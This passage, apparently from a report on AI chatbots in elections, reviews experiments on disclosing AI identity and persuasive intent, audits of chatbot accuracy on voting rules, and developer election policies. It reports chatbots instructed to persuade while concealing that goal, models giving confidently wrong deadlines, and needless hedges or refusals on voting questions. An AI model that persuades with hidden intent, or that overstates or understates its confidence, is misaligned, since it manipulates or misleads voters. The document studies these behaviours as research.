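The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project is closer in subject matter. The researchers planned a trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, for the November 2026 midterm election, using a chatbot that answers questions about registration, polling places and mail-in ballots from official sources. The trial was designed to compare the chatbot with searching for the information and with unrelated questions, and to measure knowledge, trust and likelihood of voting. When the chatbot can't find enough official material, it passes the question to a person. But no group gets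 a version of the chatbot that states its confidence differently, so the trial can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

A trial that did so would face two obstacles. Researchers can't ethically give real voters a false deadline, so they would have to rely on a chatbot's natural errors and correct them quickly, or use an invented election and give up measuring real votes. Natural errors may also be rare. If a chatbot got 2% of deadlines wrong, the researchers would need about 10,000 answers to see how people responded to 200 wrong ones. They would then have to divide those 200 among the different ways of stating uncertainty.

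## Experiments on disclosure and political persuasion

A chatbot can change someone's mind about a policy using only true statements, by selecting which ones to include. Accepting those statements isn't overreliance, since they are correct. A confidence figure doesn't address this kind of influence, because it shows how likely a claim is to be true but not whether the chatbot has left out opposing arguments.

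Suppose there are ten sound studies of a rent-control measure. Seven of them favour it if it works, and three do if it doesn't. A voter who thinks these two possibilities equally likely asks a chatbot about the evidence, and the chatbot accurately describes three favourable studies.

If the chatbot picked the studies at random, the chance of drawing three favourable ones is 35 in 120 if the measure works and 1 in 120 if it doesn't. The odds that it works are then 35 to 1, so the voter should go from 50% to about 97% confident. But if the chatbot was instructed to win support for the measure, it could have found three favourable studies in either case, so the voter should stay at 50%.

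In both cases, the chatbot could honestly attach 100% confidence to every statement. The voter needs to know how the chatbot chose the studies, which intent disclosure explains but uncertainty and identity disclosure don't.

### Many claims, most of them true

Chatbots persuade people largely by giving them a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the instructions given to persuasive chatbots. Instructions that led chatbots to make more checkable claims on average also tended to persuade people more, as measured by their attitudes after the chat. Because the instructions were randomly assigned, they caused the differences in attitudes, but they could have changed more than the number of claims.

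*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the same explanation. The number of claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders and also predicted which humans were more persuasive. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted its output.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instructions and models also produced less accurate claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was instructed to persuade with information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

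Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the same information-based instructions to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. It made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier experiments, and 95.7% of them passed an automated fact check. Claims needed only to score above 50 out of 100 to pass, which is a lenient threshold, but 70% of the claims scored at least 90.

A good confidence signal could have flagged more than a third of GPT-4o's claims under those instructions. With the newer model, every claim passed in three quarters of the conversations that contained checkable claims, so even a perfect signal would have had nothing to flag in those conversations. Confidence figures may therefore offer less protection against persuasion as models become more accurate.

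### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this chatbot to compare disclosures. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each answered questions that scored their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100. They then chatted with the chatbot for two to six rounds and answered the same questions again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that goal. They framed the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

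The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, and only the disclosure differed:

- **None:** an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label:** a card stating that the chat partner was an AI, on screen for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner throughout.
- **AI label and intent:** the same card with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion, the position it would argue for and the instructions themselves, including the one to hide its goal. The banner repeated the warning.

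| Disclosure | People | Average shift towards the policy | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label and intent | 497 | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label did not reduce persuasion, while the intent disclosure roughly halved it. The content of the chats doesn't explain the difference, because the chatbot made about the same number of claims per message in all three groups, and at least 95% of the claims in each group passed the fact check.

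### Why the AI label made no difference

An experiment can fail to find a difference because it has too few participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set the limit in advance at 3.7 points in either direction. To conclude that any effect was smaller than that, they had to reject both a reduction and an increase of 3.7 points or more, each in a separate test.

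After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, the label's estimated effect was an increase of 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies inside the equivalence limits, so the label counted as practically equivalent to no disclosure. The limit of 3.7 points was fairly generous, since a reduction that large would have removed 29% of the chatbot's effect. But the label would also have met a limit of 2.1 points, about a sixth of the effect.

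The label may have failed because it gave people no new information. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98% of the group without a label said an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. In the labeled group, 97.8% recalled the label, so it hadn't gone unnoticed.

However, prior awareness can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) studied written messages whose origin was less obvious. They showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as importing drugs or letting colleges pay student-athletes. They labelled the message as written by an expert AI or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had.

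The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, although almost everyone who saw the label believed it. People who learned that an AI had written a message were therefore about as persuaded as those who didn't know. (Older people did respond less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.)

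Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar result in live chats. GPT-4o argued with 955 people against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers described it to some participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Among those told it was an expert, 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

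Other researchers have found that it matters whether people think they are hearing from an AI or a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that the experiment involved 554 people and COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and that beliefs weakened more when people thought they were talking to a human. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, also reports mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, but such judgements don't always match how far people's attitudes move.

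Labels have a clearer effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An AI-generated picture of an event is poor evidence that the event happened, but an argument about drug prices can be just as sound if an AI wrote it.

### What Article 50 requires

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required the kind of disclosure that made no difference in the chatbot experiment. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design chatbots to tell people, by the start of the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under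 Article 50 of the AI Act*).

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avoiding overreliance among the purposes of the notice and say it should help people calibrate their trust. But, like a static disclaimer, the notice can't show people which answers to doubt. Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to state its instructions or how likely an answer is to be wrong.

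The AI label in the experiment, a card and then a permanent banner, followed the logic of Article 50 but went beyond the usual minimum. The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier contexts such as health or legal advice. Its examples don't include election information. A less visible notice than the one in the experiment is unlikely to protect people better. The experiment took place in the UK, outside the EU, and tested only persuasion, so it doesn't show whether the notices help with the law's other aims, such as preventing impersonation and fraud.

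The European Commission narrowly interprets the exception that lets providers omit a notice when a chatbot's nature is obvious. A provider can't rely on it if the general public can use the system and some users, such as children or people who know little about AI, would find its nature less obvious. A campaign might therefore still need a notice on its own chatbot, even though almost everyone recognised the chatbot in the experiment without a label.

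The guidelines come closer to intent disclosure for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making bookings or sending messages. An agent has to disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. A voter who learns that an agent works for a campaign can guess its purpose. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented every chat as campaign outreach, so their experiment can't show how much naming the sponsor would help.

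Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues matches this rule more closely, and it suggests that such labels won't make policy arguments less persuasive.

### Recognising persuasion

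The intent disclosure gave most people new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain its effect with Friestad and Wright's (1994) persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people respond more critically to a message when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them and how. Disclosing persuasive intent should therefore make the most difference when that intent isn't already obvious.

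The responses after the chat fit this account. The table shows estimated differences on scales from 1 to 7, except for warmth, which ran from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | AI label compared with no disclosure | Intent disclosure compared with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the persuasion | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| Thought the chatbot was manipulative | +0.05 | +0.62 |
| Argued back in their heads | +0.15 | +0.49 |
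| Felt warmly towards the chatbot | +1.35 | −5.02 |
| Felt angry | +0.02 | +0.13 |

The AI label's effects could all be due to chance. The intent disclosure clearly affected every measure except anger, so people seem to have scrutinised the arguments more rather than just become angrier. Without any disclosure, people scored about 4.6 out of 7 for recognising the persuasion, so the disclosure strengthened a suspicion that many of them already had.

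The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the disclosure worked. The researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift. People who had already resisted the chatbot may have been more likely to remember arguing with it.

The disclosure also combined information about the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instructions to hide that goal. The concealment might have put people off more than the goal itself, in which case a campaign that was open about its purpose would lose less influence.

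The experiment also differed from ordinary campaigning in ways that could change the size of the effect:

- The researchers selected issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, the disclosure reduced persuasion by similar amounts in the more persuadable half of the issues (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2 points).
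- People had to complete two rounds of chat. In a real campaign, a disclosure could also lead them to leave sooner or never start, which would reduce the chatbot's influence further.
- Participants had to keep the card on screen for ten seconds and saw it only once. Even so, only 79% of the intent group remembered its disclosure, and people who met such notices every day might stop reading them.

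### Warnings about bias

Instead of disclosing a chatbot's instructions, researchers can warn people that an AI may be biased. Such a warning is meant to reduce the influence of biased AI without making people reject accurate information, but studies in two areas have found the opposite.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased autocomplete suggestions also shifted writers' attitudes.

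Warnings don't seem to stop biased AI suggestions from changing people's views. Mor Naaman, one of Jakesch's co-authors, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" in a study where researchers warned people about the AI's bias before or after they used it. Participants generally didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. A general warning may do little if people can't recognise the bias when they meet it.

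DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings on a chatbot that was instructed to be truthful. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1 then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of chat.

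Before the chat, some people read that the model's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added claims about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

| Warning before the chat | Change in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the chatbot's effect |
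|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – |
| Biased training data | −0.93 | 23% |
| Biased training data and Altman's politics | −0.86 | 28% |

Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning also led people to write and argue more, and it lowered their general trust in AI chatbots. Both partisan warnings reduced belief change significantly more than a notice that AI models can be biased, with no direction specified, and that companies try to correct this.

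The warnings did not indicate whether the corrections were accurate. Democrats read that the model favoured Republican sources and Republicans read that it favoured Democratic ones, although the chatbot had the same instructions to stay truthful with both groups. By economists' standards, the warnings caused underreliance, but the chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its effect even with the stronger warning.

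Warnings failed when the AI was biased but worked when it was instructed to tell the truth. The tasks differed too much to show why. One possible reason is that people adopt a writing assistant's suggestions as their own words, whereas they treat a chatbot as an opponent in an argument. The partisan warnings also gave people a political reason to resist persuasion.

### Stated confidence in political arguments

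None of these experiments varied how confident the AI sounded while it argued for a political position. The closest is *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, in which people read about an AI fact-checker's overall accuracy. They considered a more accurate system less biased. They also considered a system described as 97% accurate less biased when the description added that it was industry-leading.

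That figure is for the whole system, not individual claims, but the result suggests how confidence figures could backfire in a political argument. If a campaign's chatbot attached an accurate confidence figure of 97% to each of seven true but one-sided claims, people might take the high figures as a sign of neutrality. Occasional hedges could have the same effect, since in the word-game experiment by Xu and colleagues, an AI seemed more trustworthy when it hedged moderately, even if it performed badly.

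An experiment could have a persuasive chatbot show some people calibrated confidence figures and tell others that it is trying to persuade them. Researchers would need to measure belief in each claim separately from support for the policy, because the figures should change only belief in the claims, while disclosing intent should mainly change support for the policy.

### What accurate messages lose

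In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, intent disclosure halved the influence of a chatbot whose claims were about 95% accurate. Some of that loss was probably appropriate because, as the rent-control example shows, true evidence should count for less if the source chose only the favourable part. The researchers measured support for policies, not belief in facts, so people may have believed the chatbot's statistics and still given its one-sided case less weight.

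Public-interest messages, such as corrections of false rumours about voting, are different because there is a right answer. The closest evidence is the 28% reduction that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, but their warning alleged political bias and did not disclose a purpose. An election office could state that it runs a chatbot to correct false rumours. That disclosure would involve no concealment and no political opponent, so it might reduce persuasion less, and perhaps very little where the purpose is already obvious.

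Even a moderate loss could matter, because such corrections already have small effects. The prebunking by Linegar and colleagues lowered agreement with election rumours by 0.32 points out of 10. Cutting that effect by 28% would leave 0.23 points, and halving it would leave 0.16.

Public bodies could also lose goodwill. People who saw the intent disclosure rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Both differences were about a third of a point on seven-point scales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that governments using chatbots to inform people and build support may face similar reactions.

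These drawbacks would mainly affect organisations that disclose their aims honestly. A health agency that admitted it wanted to raise vaccination rates would lose some influence, while a campaign that presented its chatbot as neutral would lose none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to identify political ads and name their sponsors. An auditor could compare a disclosure with the chatbot's written instructions, but would have to test the chatbot's answers to find bias from its training.

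## Audits of chatbots' answers to voters

Before the November 2026 midterms, several groups checked how often chatbots gave voters correct facts, such as registration deadlines. In an audit, researchers ask chatbots voters' questions and grade the replies against official sources. Audits cover the practical voting questions that the experiments left out, but they have no participants, so they measure the accuracy of chatbots' answers without showing how voters would act on them.

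The number of voters who consult chatbots may still be small. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, cites a late-October Pew survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. People who only read the AI summaries in search results may not have counted that as using a chatbot.

### How often the answers are wrong

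States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 replies to three basic questions about voting in six states: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. They found errors in 6.9% of Google's replies and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 replies to a longer list of questions, mostly about three of those states, and found no errors.

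The second round used different questions and fewer states, so better models may explain only part of the improvement. At least 79 of the 402 replies also contained only links, and so no claims that could be wrong. A reply could count as accurate and still leave out much of what the voter asked for. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists were incomplete. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and no written reply from either system named them all.

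De la Fuente and colleagues asked harder questions about voting in ten states, chosen partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute. For each state they wrote 15 practical questions, with advice from election officials, and five leading questions based on disputed or misleading claims. In June 2026 they asked six models every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 replies. For the practical questions, a language model first compared each reply with a prepared answer, and seven analysts then graded it by hand.

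In English, 71% of the practical replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The table gives the share of accurate and complete replies. Its Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the reported drops.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
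| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

About two thirds of the drop in Spanish came from replies that had the main fact right but left out a deadline, an exception or a step.

The largest audit, which Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, covered more than 150,000 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 close races. Its questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were closer to what people type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip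 a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

Forum AI reported a higher figure after asking four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's headline figure was that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That isn't an error rate, because an accurate answer with a poor source would also count as a failure.

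| Audit | Date | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | Factual errors on three basic questions | 7–8% |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | Factual errors on a longer list | None found |
| Forum AI (in Bloomberg Government) | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
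| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate on voting logistics | 13.9% |

Differences in the questions account for much of the table's apparent decline in chatbot performance after February 2026. Thousands of pages repeat the answer to "When is the general election in Michigan?", but the answer to "How long do I have to fix a signature that doesn't match?" may have been updated on one official page while dozens of others still give the old one.

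### Wrong answers without a warning

De la Fuente and colleagues found what they call "false certainty" on those harder questions, where a voter most needs the chatbot to express doubt. The models often gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed, without mentioning the conditions or the changes.

In Arizona, if an election office can't match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm that the signature is theirs. When a federal office was on the ballot, the limit used to be five business days after Election Day, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline was Sunday, November 8, two days earlier than under the old rule. Every model except Gemini gave the old rule, so if a voter trusted it and waited until Monday, their ballot would not have been counted.

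Other errors made voting look harder than it was. In at least one language, every model told Pennsylvanians that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could void a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Models also told Minnesotans that the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been able to be a witness since 2024.

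Asking a second chatbot would have helped little in Arizona, because five of the six agreed on the wrong deadline. No model got more than 70% of the Arizona questions fully right, and the best and worst scores were only 23 points apart. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that Arizona's current rules were hard for any model to find, while some models handled the available information about Ohio better than others. Comparing chatbots' answers could therefore have alerted voters to possible errors in Ohio, but much less often in Arizona.

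Confidence in a source can mislead in the same way. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) describes how the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted on October 20 that it had made up survey data. By then, major poll aggregators had used its numbers, and the numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races. A chatbot that repeated them had copied its sources correctly. According to Wilkins, The Washington Post examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots and usually traced false voting information to other AI-generated websites.

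An answer can also be wrong by omission. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an ID number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies explained the alternative. Of 36 replies to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained what happens without them. A confidence figure on each claim would not have shown that this information was missing.

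A lack of cited sources is a rough signal that an answer may be incomplete, and a good reason for voters to look it up. Only a third of the practical replies that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched the web in those cases. But links alone are not a good reason to trust an answer, because neither their number nor their type was clearly related to accuracy. Of the two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources of any model, 95% of them from government, while Gemini cited three times as many, only 38% from government.

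### Hedges and missing answers

None of these audits shows whether the chatbots hedged in the right places. De la Fuente and colleagues give hedged and incomplete replies the same grade, so their 16% doesn't show how many replies contained a warning. They grade replies that decline to answer separately but don't report a figure for them. In English, accurate and flawed replies already add up to 100%, so replies that decline to answer can make up about 1% at most.

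Regrading the replies in their data could answer the question. The two error rates imply that roughly 270 of the 1,800 practical replies were outdated or inaccurate. A researcher could compare the share of those replies that contain a warning with the share of accurate replies that do. The share for the wrong replies would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because different models made some of the same mistakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue offers the full data to researchers on request.

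Hedging was easier to see in replies to leading questions, such as whether voting machines can flip votes. The models refuted the false claim in 91% of replies in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed it in 1% to 2%. Gemini gave an ambiguous reply 18% of the time, and Muse Spark did so 22% of the time in English and 16% in Spanish. The other four models did so at most 4% of the time.

An ambiguous reply to a well-documented falsehood is a needless hedge. Claude gave a clear example in the 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, when it called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" although several official reviews had upheld the result. But some of the leading questions in the 2026 audit mixed truth with speculation. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other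 people's ballots, in North Carolina. One question on that topic refers to illegal harvesting in a 2018 congressional race, which did happen, and another asks how many other elections it could have influenced undetected, so a plain "no" would be more certain than the evidence allows.

Two other audits recorded many more missing answers. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner put four questions to the platforms in English and Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The platforms refused, returned an error or gave no answer to voting questions 14% of the time in English and 32% in Spanish. They describe all of these as platforms declining to answer, but some were technical failures. Others may have resulted from company policy, since the audit covers Google's search summaries, which Google has at times switched off for elections. A Spanish-speaking voter goes without an answer in each case,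 but a developer would have to fix a crash and an over-cautious rule differently.

The Washington Post's test came closest to separating missing answers from wrong ones. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name a district it was wrong 22% of the time. Wilkins presents the 48% as an error rate, but for every 100 addresses the figures work out as follows:

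- 48 with no district
- 41 with the right district
- 11 with the wrong district.

The 11 wrong answers could do more harm than the 48 that gave no district, because a voter who isn't given a district knows they still have to look it up, if the chatbot says it couldn't find one.

### Sending voters to an official source

In States United's second round, ChatGPT referred voters to their state's election site far more often on some questions than on others.

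| Question | ChatGPT mentioned a state election site | Google's written summaries mentioned one |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my closest polling location? | 88.2% | 100% |
| All other questions | 33.6% | 50% |

According to States United, both systems have to send voters to the state's lookup tool because neither can match an address to a precinct. So they referred voters mainly when they had no answer of their own. For registration deadlines, they should refer voters more often when they do give an answer, because a voter who has been given a date is less likely to look for an official page unprompted.

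Companies can also place the referral outside the answer. When people ask about voting, Anthropic's Claude website displays a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service from the non-profit Democracy Works. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that the sample banner also warns that Claude's information may be out of date. The banner is a static disclaimer, but its link gives voters a way to check the information. States United recommends such banners because they don't depend on the model getting every answer right and would still work if a company changed how it formats replies.

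Referrals to official sources are often less useful in Spanish answers. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

### Google's switch from summaries to links

In late January 2026, questions about voting typed into Google in a private browser window returned written summaries averaging 224.5 words. On or around February 2, in the middle of States United's second round, Google replaced many of these summaries with the line "Here are top web results for exploring this topic" and a list of links. The change created something close to a natural experiment on withholding answers.

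Google may still have been adjusting the change, because summaries came back on some days in February, including February 10 to 12, and then disappeared again. In spot checks, questions on other subjects still got summaries on the same days. The researchers also used a Google account with a history of browsing websites sceptical of elections. All 79 of its replies were lists of links, but they all dated from February 2 or later, so the account's history may not have been the reason.

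| | Written summaries | Lists of links |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of text | 224.5 words | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Text recommends a state election site | 55.6% | 0% |

Voters lost the answer and any guidance about which link to open first. They also lost the explanation of steps that may be spread over several official pages, such as how to request a mail ballot. In return, they got more sources and no AI-written claims that could be wrong. Removing those claims helped only a little if the summaries were as accurate as States United found that winter, and more if their accuracy was closer to what the later audits found.

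The fall to 0% makes the change look worse than it was, because States United counted a referral only if the text of the reply recommended the state's site, and the new format had no text to do so. The lists in the private window still contained an average of 1.6 links to state government sites, so a voter who knew to look for the official link could often have found one. The lists also contained an average of 4.5 links to non-profits that States United considers trustworthy and 0.7 to mixed or unreliable sources such as Reddit.

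How much this matters depends on the question. In the BallotBot experiment, the official voter guide served Californians as well as a chatbot did on basic questions, but not on in-depth ones. Those using the guide had an easier task than someone facing a list of ten links, though, because they already had the right document.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The answer gave the aims as improving accuracy, reducing made-up answers, addressing publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. States United takes the last as an acknowledgement of commercial motives, but the answer is poor evidence of why Google acted, because a language model has no special access to its maker's decisions and can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

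Another possible explanation for the February 2026 change is that Google returned to an earlier policy. In 2024, it restricted its Gemini chatbot's replies to election questions and extended the restrictions to the AI summaries in search. When Bernard tried Google in June, the default search still left out AI content on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, answered. A voter could therefore get an answer or a list of links, depending on which Google product they used.

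By September, Google was moving towards supplying official data instead. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced official resources and interactive tools for AI summaries, AI Mode and Gemini. Democracy Works gets its data on polling places, early voting sites and drop-off locations from state and local election officials, according to its *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

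### Whether chatbots should answer at all

Page Gardner, who founded Innovating for the Public Good, thinks AI systems that get simple facts wrong "should not be in the business of providing them". One way to test this view is to use the earlier model of a voter's choices, in which acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −4, and looking up the answer is worth 0.5.

If voters act on every answer, 100 answers with an error rate of e are worth 100 × (1 − 5e). If the chatbot withholds all 100 and refers people to an official source, the referrals are worth 50 times the share of people who follow them. The table applies these formulas to the error rates for voting questions in Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner.

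| Answers from | Wrong or outdated | Value of acting on 100 answers | A referral alone is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10% | 50 | Never, though it ties if everyone follows it |
| All platforms | 13.9% | 30.5 | More than 61% follow it |
| Copilot | 25% | −25 | Always |
| Claude | 33% | −67 | Always |

On these figures, Gardner would be right about Claude and Copilot. But the table counts every wrong or outdated answer as equally harmful, and fewer than half of them were judged in the audit to be capable of misleading a voter (5.9% of all answers, compared with 13.9% that were wrong or outdated). If that proportion held for each platform, about 14% of Claude's answers could mislead a voter, and withholding Claude's answers would be better only if at least about 58% of voters followed the referral. For ChatGPT, the share would be about 4%, and withholding its answers would leave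 voters worse off no matter how many followed the referral.

A blanket rule is also cruder than necessary. Models could answer when the election date is beyond dispute and withhold or flag an answer about Arizona's signature deadline, if they could tell the two kinds of question apart. A developer could start by keeping a list of rules that have changed since the last election and having the chatbot check an official source before answering questions about them.

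### What the replies leave out about voters

The audits' error rates do not measure overreliance. An error harms a voter only if they believe it and act on it, and the audits did not record whether anyone did. A voter who read the wrong Arizona deadline might have called the county to check it, while another might have given up after getting a correct but hedged answer.

The replies tested may also differ from those voters saw. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which don't necessarily include the instructions, filters and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products, and which wouldn't show Claude's banner. The researchers tested Meta's model by hand in its own chatbot, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. They asked each question once in a fresh conversation. Real conversations could go worse,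 since people ask follow-up questions and press for the answer they expect.

Small differences between models are also unreliable when each question is asked only once. The researchers saw the same model get a rule right in one reply and wrong in another.

Audits also go out of date quickly. The June replies came before OpenAI connected ChatGPT to voting data from Democracy Works, a link that OpenAI announced was live on October 20. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since June. These models may find current rules more reliably, but they can still copy an old page. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous checks so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI systems affect politics. Google's change of format supports their argument, since an audit finished in January would have described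 a product that many voters no longer saw in February.

### What developers' own rules require

The confident errors in the audits break rules that developers have set for themselves. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Its first version, in 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
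3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

In this order, a needless hedge counts as a fault, but a much smaller one than a confident error. The order also conflicts with the ratings in the experiments on refusals, where people preferred a false answer to none. For a voting deadline, the third and fourth places could easily swap, because a voter who is given a hedged wrong date and checks it can end up better off than one who gets a bare "I don't know" and gives up.

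Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have. Under it, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should avoid unnecessary caveats. Neither document specifies how doubtful a voting rule has to be before a model needs to give a warning, and the models seem to have got that decision wrong in Arizona.

OpenAI's election policy for 2026 is to use Democracy Works data and link to official sources so that people can check the details. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes the TurboVote banner and reminds readers that Claude can make mistakes. Both policies could reduce errors and make checking easier, but neither mentions telling users how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

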